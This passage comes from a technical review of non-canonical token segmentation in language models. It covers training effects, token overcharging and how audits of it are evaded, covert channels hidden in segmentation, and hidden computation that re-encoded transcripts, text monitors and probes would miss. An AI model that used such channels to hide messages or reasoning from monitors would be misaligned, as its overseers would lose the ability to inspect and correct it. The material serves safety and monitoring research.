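| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

There is no clear trend with size among the Qwen models. R also depended on which token was split. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting the first token that could be split gave an R of 0.715, and splitting the last gave 0.433.

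The training method accounts for part of the effect. Most of the tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When Dong and Qin trained all the model's parameters instead, average R over six split rates fell from 0.764 to 0.511. The optimizer, which turns the raw gradient into a parameter change, also enlarged the effect of small edits. For one random split per answer, R was 0.426 when measured on the raw gradient alone.

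A large difference in one update might not matter if the differences cancelled out over many updates, so Dong and Qin checked whether they pointed in a common direction across batches. Their measure is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With a third of the tokens split, it was 0.145, compared with 0.011 for the differences between ordinary batches, so the differences from splitting would cancel only partly, at least for updates from the same starting point. With one random split per answer, the measure was only 0.037.

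Real pipelines change far fewer tokens than the experiment behind the 0.556 result. In Dong and Qin's audit, re-encoding changed at most about one-fiftieth as large a share of tokens, and it mostly merged tokens, whereas the experiment split them. The ratio therefore describes how sensitive an update is, but not how much harm drift does in practice.

### Why reweighting doesn't repair the mismatch

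Training programs often correct for small differences between their token probabilities and the serving program's by adjusting each token's weight in the update. The correction compares the two probabilities for the same token, so it doesn't work when the tokens are different. The vLLM post makes this point, and Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables.

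Their smallest example has four possible texts, aa, ab, ba and bb. The model writes "ab" and earns a reward. If each text is a single token, the update raises the probability of "ab" and pushes the other three down. The likelier ones receive a stronger push, so the ratio between "ba" and "bb" changes:

change in log [P(ba) / P(bb)] = λ × [P(bb) − P(ba)],

where λ is the weight of the update. If each letter is its own token, the update adjusts the choice of the first letter and the choice that follows "a". It never touches the choice that follows "b", so the ratio between "ba" and "bb" stays as it was. Unless those two texts are equally likely, only a weight of zero makes the two results agree.

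The proof doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because the network's parameters affect many tokens at once instead of being divided into separate tables. The evidence for real models is that a large difference remained under all five token weightings that Dong and Qin tried.

### Finished training runs

Dong and Qin also tested whether segmentation affects final accuracy. They trained 18 pairs of Qwen2.5-0.5B models on grade-school maths problems, with 300 updates each. The two models in a pair learned from the same fixed set of answers in the same order, but a tenth of the tokens were split for one of them.

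The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero. Dong and Qin had planned to leave out pairs in which this model scored below 10%. Doing so removes two pairs and raises the lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But dropping pairs only when this model does badly favours it, so Dong and Qin report the result for all 18 pairs first.

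The comparison is inconclusive mainly because training is noisy. When both models in a pair trained on the original tokens and only the order of the data differed, the gap between them had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the models also never generated new answers during training, so a segmentation habit could not compound.

### What a trainer can reward

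Training can probably shape a model's segmentation directly if the pipeline keeps the token IDs, but not if it discards them. This is an inference from how the updates work, and none of these studies tested it.

Suppose a model writes "then" as the two tokens [th, en] in an answer that scores better than its other answers to the same question. A trainer that keeps the token IDs makes "th" more likely, and "en" more likely after it. A trainer that re-encodes the text makes the single token "then" more likely, although the model didn't produce that token. Over many answers, the first trainer can reinforce a segmentation that tends to occur with high rewards, whatever the reason, while the second reinforces the canonical tokens instead.

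Keeping the IDs doesn't generally favour unusual segmentations. If a segmentation is unrelated to the reward, it should appear in good and bad answers alike, and the changes to its probability should roughly cancel. Re-encoding doesn't prevent unusual segmentations. When an answer containing [th, en] scores badly, the re-encoding trainer lowers the probability of the single token "then" instead, which could leave [th, en] relatively more likely than before.

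If training restores the original token IDs, a model can read its own earlier segmentation in later turns and could learn to rely on it. An ordinary chat interface re-encodes earlier turns, so there the model could do this only within a single reply.

### Charging for a longer segmentation

Customers usually pay by the token, but the text they receive doesn't determine how many tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies how a dishonest provider could exploit this. In its example, a model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, [Dam, ascus], but the provider reports four, [Da, ma, s, cus]. The paper's simulations on open models show that such overcharging is possible, but not that any provider does it.

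A customer who has the tokenizer can encode the reply and count the canonical tokens, but a higher count on the bill doesn't prove that the provider misreported it, because models sometimes generate non-canonical tokenizations. Only the provider knows which tokens the model generated. With a proprietary model, the provider could even publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to split tokens at random, which takes almost no computation and can continue until every token is a single character. Competition could make this more tempting. A provider that advertises a price per token 20% below a rival's could report 1.25 times as many tokens, earn the same amount for each reply, and attract more customers.

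Velasco and colleagues then considered a stricter rule that also makes the provider reveal the probability of every possible next token. Top-p sampling allows only the most likely tokens that together cover a share p of the probability, so a reported sequence is plausible only if every token in it was allowed at its position. Finding the longest plausible segmentation is NP-hard, but a provider can profit from misreporting without finding it.

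Their method splits a reply's tokens a set number of times, starting with the token with the highest ID. BPE creates long tokens late, so high IDs tend to belong to long tokens. The provider then runs the model once over the new sequence to check that it is plausible. If it is, the provider reports the new sequence; otherwise, it reports the true one. More splits bring in more money when the sequence passes but make it less likely to pass, so the best number of splits depends on the setting.

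On 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, with Llama-3.2-1B, the method let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, 1.8% at p = 0.95 and 0.28% at p = 0.90. A lower p permits fewer unusual tokens, which leaves less room to cheat. All three figures are for a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. Velasco and colleagues report that the method works at temperatures above 1.0, which are common in creative writing, so the figures shouldn't be applied to lower temperatures. The extra income exceeded the cost of the check over a wide range of profit margins.

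### Paying by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose that providers charge by the character. To remove the incentive to misreport tokens, all segmentations of a text must cost the same. One of these segmentations consists of single characters, so if the price of a reply is the sum of its tokens' prices, each token must cost as much as the characters in it.

A provider could switch to per-character pricing by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. Average profits would stay about the same, but the profit on individual replies would vary, because a reply with short tokens costs more per character to generate. In a simulation with Llama-3.2-1B and a 20% profit margin before the switch, the provider made money on 92.4% of replies. The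 others had few characters per token, as replies to prompts in languages other than English often do. A provider might respond by charging more for those languages. It could also still earn more by making its model wordier.

### Audits by a third party

Another option is to have an independent auditor check the counts. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, assume that the auditor knows the model's next-token probabilities. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text and subtracts this from the reported number. The result, E, is the evidence of overcharging. The auditor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1, and updates it after each reply:

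new M = old M × (1 + λE),

where λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If M goes above 20, the auditor flags the provider, and the chance of flagging an honest one is at most 5%. In tests with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, this caught several simple forms of misreporting within about 70 replies.

Hoque and colleagues simulated a provider that knows how the test works. It added 10,000 tokens to every tenth count and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 replies, the total overcharge was 50.85%, and the test never flagged it. This works because the test multiplies its score, M, by a factor for each count. With λ = 0.01, for example, nine counts that are 41 tokens too low multiply M by 0.59⁹, or about 0.009, and one that is 10,000 too high multiplies it by 101, so the ten together leave M slightly lower than before.

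A simpler check would probably catch that scheme. The figures imply that an honest reply averaged about 1,900 tokens, which in English is usually fewer than 10,000 characters. A reported count of nearly 12,000 tokens would exceed the number of characters, which is impossible for plain English text. But Hoque and colleagues also found that adding 2,000 tokens to every other reply escaped detection, because the auditor's estimates tended to be too high. By the same arithmetic, this overcharges users by a similar amount, but the counts are believable. The researchers recommend independent metering, for example by secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs the result.

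### Price differences without misreporting

Bills can differ for the same text even when the provider is honest. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence into German twice with identical wording. One translation took 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the second would cost 7.7% more.

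In Chatzi and colleagues' repeated tests in German, the longest version of the same text cost up to 15% more than the shortest. The differences may not average out in longer texts, because models tend to repeat their unusual splits. Charging by the character would remove these differences, but Chatzi and colleagues suspect that providers would be reluctant to adopt it because their profit margins would vary.

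## How much a choice of segmentation could signal

Anyone who can choose between [then] and [th, en] can send a one-bit message to a reader who knows the code and sees the tokens. An observer who sees only the word "then" can't tell which was chosen. The choice is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something that has another purpose and that observers don't check.

### What the channel needs

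A covert channel in segmentation needs a sender who can choose the segmentation, a receiver who gets the token IDs, and an observer who either sees only the text or never compares the tokens with the canonical tokenization.

The sender could be a program or a model. A program that handles token IDs can replace one token with two at any time. A model can choose a segmentation only through the tokens it writes, and most non-canonical tokens that models write in ordinary use seem accidental.

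The receiver needs both the token IDs and the sender's tokenizer. Most systems pass on only text, so few receivers have both. The most likely receivers are the sending model itself later in the same reply, another copy of that model in a system that forwards IDs, and a program that reads stored IDs.

An observer who re-encodes the text can find every non-canonical stretch, though not what a message in it means.

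Research on hidden messages often starts from the "prisoners' problem", in which two prisoners make plans in letters that a warden reads. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* that sending token IDs over a public channel would itself make the warden suspicious. This objection is weaker inside AI systems, where serving programs and training programs routinely exchange token IDs.

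### The upper bound

A message of b bits picks out one of 2ᵇ possibilities. If a text has N segmentations, the choice among them can therefore carry at most

log₂ N bits.

For "then" in the toy vocabulary, N is 6 and the limit is 2.6 bits. For "Tokens" under the Llama 2 tokenizer, N is 52 and the limit is 5.7 bits. The one-paragraph abstract with more than 10²⁶⁷ segmentations could carry about 887 bits, or 110 letters at one byte each, in addition to its text.

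A sender would have to choose every segmentation equally often to use all of this capacity. Most segmentations of a long text split it into many short tokens, so the token count would rise sharply, and even an observer who saw only the text and the bill might notice.

An observer who has the token IDs and knows the model's probabilities is much harder to fool. Qi and colleagues describe the usual standard, under which a hidden message is perfectly secure if the sender's outputs have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary ones. The sender must then use each segmentation only as often as the model would by itself. The limit becomes the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable it is:

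H = −Σ p log₂ p, over all segmentations of the text,

where p is the share of the text's probability that belongs to each segmentation. For "Tokens", Llama 2 puts about 99.6% on the canonical sequence. Even if the other 51 segmentations shared the remaining 0.4% equally, H would be only 0.06 bits, about a hundredth of the 5.7 bits above.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has 1,000 canonical tokens and the sender splits 40 of them in two, at freely chosen positions. There are C(1000, 40) ways to choose 40 positions out of 1,000, so the positions alone can carry

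log₂ C(1000, 40) ≈ 238 bits,

or about 30 letters.

In the audit by Dong and Qin, at most 0.08% of tokens, or 0.8 in 1,000, differed from the canonical ones. An observer who compares the tokens with the canonical ones would therefore expect about one split but find 40. If splits occurred independently at that rate, the chance of 40 or more in one text would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

A sender who wants to match the background must average no more than 0.8 splits per 1,000 tokens. In n tokens, positions with an average rate of p can carry at most

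n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.0008, this is 9.4 bits, enough to choose among almost 700 messages agreed in advance. The sender loses about 96% of the 238 bits. (Exactly one split in every text would carry slightly more, log₂ 1,000 or about 10 bits. But about 45% of ordinary texts would have no split at all, so a long run of texts with exactly one would look odd.)

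Most of the assumptions behind the 9-bit figure favour the sender: that every token can be split, that a split looks equally natural anywhere, that splits occur independently, and that the observer only counts them. The calculation also assumes that the receiver gets every ID unchanged and that the sender never writes a non-canonical token by accident.

Real capacity would be lower. Some tokens are single characters and can't be split. Non-canonical tokens occur naturally more often in rare words, code and some languages, so a split in a common English word would stand out to an observer who checked split locations. A model that sometimes splits words by accident would also garble its own messages unless it repeated them or otherwise protected them against errors, which uses up capacity.

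Non-canonical tokens occur in clusters, which lowers the limit further. The audit's highest rate is about one cluster per 3,250 tokens, and the positions of clusters at that rate carry at most about 4 bits per 1,000 tokens.

The limit could be higher because the calculation counts only positions, and a sender could also choose how to split each token. If every token had five alternatives, as "then" does, this would add 2.3 bits per split, or about 2 bits per text at the background rate. A higher background rate would raise the limit more. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, sampled English, Chinese and Japanese texts from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that up to 8 in 1,000 tokens were non-canonical. At that rate, the same formula gives 67 bits. An observer therefore needs to know the background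 rate for the specific model, language and sampling method.

These limits apply only if somebody compares the tokens. Otherwise, the sender can use all 238 bits, or more with more splits. Even one bit can matter if the two sides have agreed on what it means, for example whether to go ahead with a plan.

### One text and many texts

A sender can exceed the average rate in one text more safely than in many. Suppose an observer flags every text of 1,000 tokens that has four or more splits. If ordinary splits are independent and average 0.8 per text, this rule wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary texts. A sender who never uses more than three splits avoids being flagged and can signal about 27 bits in a text. But if the sender kept using three splits, the observer would soon see that the sender's texts averaged far more than 0.8.

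Over long stretches of text, the sender can hide some extra splits within chance variation. A million tokens would contain about 800 non-canonical ones, with a standard deviation of about 28, so 28 extra splits would look like ordinary variation and 800 extra would not. For a hundred million tokens, the standard deviation would be about 283, so the sender could safely add only ten times as many splits to a text a hundred times longer.

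This is an instance of the square root law, which researchers worked out mainly for messages hidden in images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* argues that, under the right conditions, the capacity of an image or other cover should grow with the square root of its size. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the limit as about √n altered symbols out of n, which can hide a number of bits proportional to √n log n. The log n factor fits the worked example, where choosing which one of n positions to split carries log₂ n bits.

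The law applies to senders who can't imitate ordinary output exactly. With perfect imitation, capacity grows in proportion to length, and a million tokens at the background rate could carry about 9,400 bits. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, such imitation is unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because nobody knows the material's statistics perfectly. A program that samples from a language model has access to the model's probabilities, so it could come much closer to perfect imitation. A model that chose its own segmentations would have to learn to imitate its usual error pattern, and nobody has shown that a model can do this.

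The observer has a baseline here that is often missing for other kinds of hidden message. A token sequence has a canonical form, unlike the wording of an ordinary sentence, and the company that runs the model can measure how often ordinary outputs depart from it. Classical detection methods need to know what signals without hidden messages look like, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

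### Hidden messages sent as text

Text steganography means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In versions that use language models, the secret message determines which of the likely next tokens the sender picks, and a receiver with the same model works backwards from the text to the message. The wording carries the message, and segmentation matters only because the receiver has to recover the sender's tokens from plain text.

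This recovery sometimes fails. If the sender writes "nobody" as [no, body] and the receiver's tokenizer returns the single token "nobody", the receiver misreads that step. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong token history, so the rest of the message is usually lost too.

*Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Nozaki and Murawaki, 2022) was early in measuring how often a receiver splits model-generated text into different tokens than the sender used. It credits Ueoka and colleagues (2021) with first noticing the problem. Nozaki and Murawaki hid 64 random bits in each of 10,000 texts per language, using medium-sized GPT-2 models. The receiver recovered different tokens in 6.25% of the Japanese texts, 3.89% of the Russian ones and 1.18% of the English ones. Ordinary error-correcting codes help little, because one wrong token affects everything after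 it. Removing ambiguous tokens from the sender's choices prevented all failures but reduced capacity by 4% to 8%.

Larger models have the same problem. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, hid random 128-bit messages in texts from three models. The table shows how often the receiver failed to extract the message. The last three columns, from a separate test without hidden messages, show how many texts of each length changed when decoded and encoded again.

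| Model and language | Failed messages | Changed at 50 tokens | Changed at 200 tokens | Changed at 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, English | about 10% | 8.1% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Swallow-7B, Japanese | about 5% | 5.0% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | about 7% | 11.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

The failure rates are roughly what we would expect from the length of the texts. At about three bits per token, a 128-bit message takes around 43 tokens, and the failure rates are close to the share of 50-token texts that changed. When Yan and Murawaki limited Llama to its four most likely tokens at each step, each token carried only 1.11 bits on average. The messages then took about 115 tokens, and 20% of them failed.

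Some of these mismatches have causes other than resegmentation. Llama often wrote the special markers for the start and end of a text, which caused lasting mismatches under the tokenizer's default settings. The other two models often wrote tokens that hold only part of a multi-byte character. This may be why more than 80% of their initial mismatches disappeared as the text continued, compared with 9% of Llama's.

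Jiang proves that a broad class of methods must lose some capacity because of this ambiguity. These methods never fail, leave the model's probabilities unchanged and run the model on only one token history. Suppose the likely next tokens include both "week" and "weekend". Text that begins with "weekend" could come from the single token or from "week" followed by "end", so the sender can't safely use the choice between "week" and "weekend" to encode part of the message. Such choices account for 7.0% to 9.0% of the entropy in selecting the next piece of text, and these methods must give up at least that much. The loss is much larger than the rate of non-canonical tokens because the sender has to rule out ambiguity at every step, even when it is unlikely to occur.

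Jiang also measured how much choice the models have between duplicate tokens, such as Gemma 2's two tokens for "q". In ordinary sampling, this choice amounted to less than 0.0001 bits per token for all three models, so a sender who used duplicates only as often as the model does could send less than 0.1 bits per 1,000 tokens.

All this work treats segmentation as a source of errors because the receiver gets only text. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), for example, measures success only by the tokens the receiver reconstructs from the text. If a system passes on only text, a message in the segmentation is lost, whereas a message in the wording usually gets through.

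A signal in look-alike or invisible characters is more robust than one in segmentation because the characters are part of the text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) uses both kinds of character to mark text. Ordinary copying and pasting removes the invisible characters, but a detector can still find the mark. It then needs about 93 characters of Lao, compared with about two of English. Converting look-alikes to a standard form and standardizing the spaces erases the mark in every language.

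### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens that lets a detector identify the text as the model's output. The detector usually receives only text, so the pattern weakens if the detector segments that text differently from the model.

Yan and Murawaki tested four watermarks with a method that prevents most lasting mismatches. When a token causes a mismatch, the program waits a few tokens to see whether it goes away. If it doesn't, the program returns to that point and picks another token. With Llama-2-7B, the strength of the watermark signal rose for all four, from 7.58 to 7.73 for one typical scheme and from 21.43 to 23.60 for the one that gained most. (The two schemes use different scales.)

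The gain in detection was small. On unaltered text, a standard measure of how well the detector separates marked from unmarked texts stayed the same for two schemes, rose from 0.952 to 0.956 for one, and fell from 0.998 to 0.995 for another. The measure improved most clearly when an attacker replaced about 40% of the tokens, rising from 0.843 to 0.880 for one scheme. Yan and Murawaki explain that a mismatch affects the detector's score only at nearby tokens, whereas in steganography it can ruin the rest of the message.

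Watermarks that carry a longer message are more fragile. In *Look It Up* (2026), each token encodes one bit, so an extra or missing token can shift all the bits after it. The program therefore checks after every token that re-encoding the text gives the same number of tokens, and samples again if the number differs. This check misses cases where a token boundary moves but the count stays the same.

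### Whether anyone has tested segmentation as a carrier

No published experiment appears to have used segmentation itself to send a hidden message. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted in August 2026, raises the possibility that models could exchange messages this way undetected by monitors that read only text, but it reports no test of the idea. The only evidence it cites on the related question of hidden computation is about how models read other segmentations.

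Several studies have tested whether language models can hide messages in the wording of a text rather than in its segmentation. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning to hide messages in visible text. The models showed only rudimentary ability, which improved markedly when they received an explicit algorithm. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* reviews attempts to get models to hide information in their chains of thought, which also produced only rudimentary or one-bit results. Hiding information in wording was hard for the models tested, but these studies don't show whether segmentation would be easier.

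Some experiments vary the segmentation for purposes other than sending a message. When Geh and colleagues (2024) write of a "signal" in tokenization space, they mean information about the right answer to a question. They improved the accuracy of Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M by combining the probabilities that each model gave to several segmentations of each possible answer. A commenter on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* trained a tiny model to use separate digit tokens for addition, which is an example of hidden computation.

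The agenda's own preliminary experiments come closest to showing a transmission. Each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would also be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. For OLMo-7B, the factor was 2.6 within the next two words and still 1.35 after thirty to sixty words. When half the words in a prompt were non-canonical, models wrote non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as with a canonical prompt, although both prompts had the same text.

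Some information about the segmentation of a prompt therefore reaches the segmentation of the reply, but only the amount of fragmentation carries over, not a chosen pattern. According to the agenda, random changes to the prompt can have similar effects, so the models may simply become less predictable after any unusual input. A direct test would have a model encode each of several messages in the same text and check whether a receiver with the token IDs could tell them apart.

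## Hidden computation and what monitors can see

Unlike sending a hidden message, using extra tokens for computation doesn't require a receiver. A model runs once for every token it writes, so it could get more rounds of computation by splitting the same text into more tokens. Re-encoding the text leaves the words unchanged but removes the evidence of those extra rounds.

### Why an extra token adds computation

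In one run of the model, called a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions. A result that forms in the last layer can reach the first layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a measure. They break a model's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, they calculate that it is at most

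4,370 + 8 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to this limit, whereas writing one more token gives the model a whole new pass. At the greatest length the models accept, the limit is 4,490 steps for this model and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the measure to support chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down some intermediate results, and a monitor can read them. But to judge how much the model worked out between two written results, the monitor has to know how many tokens the model wrote.

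An extra pass is most useful when the added token contains a result that later passes can use. If a model has already chosen the word "then", writing [th, en] instead of [then] gives it one more pass, but "th" adds no new information unless the model uses the split itself to encode something for later passes. With a number, the model can write one digit before computing the others, then use that digit to compute the next.

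Addition is a good example. Suppose a model writes sums backwards, starting with the units, as people do on paper. Each new digit depends partly on whether the previous column produced a carry. It did if the two digits there add up to 10 or more, and it didn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the column produced a carry only if it received one, in which case the digit the model just wrote is 0 rather than 9. A model that writes one digit at a time therefore never has to look back more than one column, while a model that writes the whole sum as one token has to work out the carries through every column in a single pass.

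### A toy model that adds digit by digit

Brendan Long, a commenter on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, built a tiny model to demonstrate this. It has two layers, and its hidden state at each position is only 16 numbers. Long trained it on three-digit addition in a mix of formats, with tokens of one to three digits. The model learned to add when both the question and the answer used one-digit tokens, but failed with multi-digit tokens.

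To make the task easier, Long reversed the numbers and padded them with zeros, so 57 + 68 = 125 became "750 + 860 = 521". The model writes the answer as [5, 2, 1]. If a program saves the text and encodes it again with multi-digit tokens, the answer becomes [521], and the whole sequence shrinks from 13 tokens to 7, including the start and end markers. The new transcript seems to show the model adding two three-digit numbers in one step, which this model can't do.

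Long described the experiment in comments and shared the code, but hadn't written it up formally. It shows that such a model can exist, but not that one would develop by itself. Long trained the model directly on one-digit answers, supplying the correct earlier digits at each step, and chose its size so that it would succeed in one format and fail in the other.

It is also unclear whether the model failed with multi-digit tokens because it had too few steps. According to Long, models start to succeed with three-digit tokens at a width of about 64. If those wider models also had two layers, a single pass was already deep enough, and the original model was too narrow. The experiment also changed the tokens of both the question and the answer. There are 1,000 possible three-digit tokens but only ten digits, and a model with a width of 16 may struggle to represent so many. A cleaner test would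 keep the question's tokens the same and change only the answer's.

Another researcher in the discussion objected that arithmetic is much narrower than ordinary language. They thought training might encourage a model to compute in non-canonical tokens in one narrow area, but didn't expect the behavior to spread to others.

Many current tokenizers also make the trick impossible, because they give every digit its own token. Others group up to three digits, but Long found that modern models don't seem to write numbers with non-canonical tokens. Dong and Qin's audit also found very few non-canonical addition answers. Models with awkward digit tokens apparently haven't learned on their own to split numbers, and Long counts this as evidence against the trick arising without direct training.

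Models might well benefit from grouping digits into tokens differently. Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on ten-digit arithmetic by regrouping the digits in the question. They changed only how the model read numbers, but a model also reads its own intermediate results later in the same reply, so it could benefit from writing those with better groupings too.

Long planned to try harder to prompt models, including larger ones, to write non-canonical tokens. A second planned test would train a model by reinforcement learning while a monitor penalized something in the re-encoded text. The penalty would encourage the model to move computation into the segmentation, so the test could show whether this behavior arises without direct training. Long also considered running reinforcement learning on GPT-2, which has irregular digit tokens and sometimes writes non-canonical digits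 by default. No results from these tests appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Evidence from filler tokens

The closest evidence from large models concerns filler tokens, meaningless tokens such as dots placed between a question and its answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 large models arithmetic problems and told them to answer without reasoning. In some runs, they inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the solution.

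| Model | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | Multi-step arithmetic, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 82.7% | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% | 9.7% |

Some models therefore benefit from extra tokens without any special training, but the benefit varies with the model and the task. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it already solved at least 98.5% of the problems in each set without filler.

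Baherwani and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication while it generated its own filler. With filler, at least one of eight attempts was correct only 1.07 percentage points more often. On a later test of 10,000 problems, the trained model got 73.30% right with filler and 73.19% without it, a difference well within chance. Training had improved the model's multiplication but not its use of the extra tokens.

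This result makes it somewhat less likely that reinforcement learning would teach a model a private code based on segmentation. The model gained almost nothing, although it was free to choose its filler and the prompt told it that it could encode its reasoning in the choice and order of the tokens.

The result is less informative about numbers written digit by digit. Writing them this way requires no private code, because each digit has its ordinary meaning and is already part of the answer. Unlike in the usual training setup, Baherwani and colleagues applied the reward only to the answer tokens, so the filler received no direct reward. But if a model splits a number in its answer and the trainer keeps the token IDs, the reward applies directly to the digits. The training experiments covered only one model.

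*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a larger benefit from self-generated filler in another model, Kimi K2.5, without any training. When the model was asked to produce 25 counting tokens before answering, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%. The 45.8% figure covers only attempts in which the model produced the filler as asked, so it may overstate the gain.

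Better answers after extra tokens don't prove that the model worked on the question at those tokens. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% by adding filler tokens. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. A study of non-canonical tokens would need the same kind of control.

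### Four kinds of inspection

The table shows what four kinds of inspection have to work with when a model has written Long's answer as [5, 2, 1].

| Inspection | What it receives for the answer | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reads the text | The characters "521" | The token boundaries |
| A monitor model reads the re-encoded text | Its own tokenizer's canonical tokens, such as [521] | The original token boundaries |
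| A probe runs on the re-encoded transcript | The hidden state at [521] from a new run of the model | The original token boundaries and hidden states |
| A probe runs on the original activations | The hidden states at 5, 2 and 1 from the original run | Nothing, but the probe may misread unfamiliar states |

### Reading the text

A person who reads the text sees every word and digit the model wrote, so the segmentation doesn't hide a harmful plan that the reasoning states openly. But the reader may misjudge how the model reached its answer. If the model wrote "521" as more than one token, a reader who assumes it was a single token will overestimate what the model can do in one pass and underestimate how many passes went into the text.

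This error is limited because every ordinary token adds at least one character or part of one. An English token averages about four characters, so splitting an English text into single characters would give the model about four times as many passes as there are canonical tokens, and the difference would show in the actual token count. In ordinary English text, the error is tiny because models write very few non-canonical tokens.

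A monitor model that reads re-encoded text also does not receive the original tokenization. But re-encoding protects the monitor, because unusual segmentations can make a safety classifier misjudge a request.

Text-based monitoring has larger known weaknesses unrelated to segmentation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged being influenced. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer didn't, so a monitor that read only answers would have missed it. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The paper recommends checking the model's activations as well as its reasoning and answers. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a specially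 trained model revealed less of its reasoning even when nobody told it to hide anything.

Even so, many researchers want to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) call the chain of thought a valuable tool for overseeing current models and propose that developers track and report opaque serial depth. They found that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years, and they cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. The depth could rise sharply if developers adopted designs that feed hidden states back into the model without turning them into words.

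Sheffield and colleagues count outputs as readable if, roughly, the model learned the tokens by imitating human-readable material and developers haven't added new kinds of output or changed the type of data the tokens represent. Outputs still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the reasoning hard to follow. Under these rules, the tokens 5, 2 and 1 should count as readable whether or not the sequence is canonical. A model that learned to reason in non-canonical tokens would therefore have the same measured depth as before. That seems reasonable for an inspector who has the original tokens, because each piece is legible, but an inspector who has only the re-encoded text would see fewer readable steps than the model took.

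### Running a probe on a re-encoded transcript

A probe reads hidden states, but it still depends on text if the system saved only the transcript. A program then has to re-encode the transcript and run the model again to get hidden states for the probe. Long suggests that a badly designed monitor might do this to look for concerning behavior, and that a model could evade it by writing non-canonical tokens. Nobody has shown that a model can learn to evade a monitor this way.

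In Long's example, the model originally had to work out only the digit 5 at the equals sign. It worked out 2 after writing 5, and 1 after writing 2. In the new run, the answer is the single token [521], so the positions where the model worked out 2 and 1 no longer exist. The hidden state at [521] contains the answer only because the program supplied it as input, so a probe there can't show how the model arrived at it.

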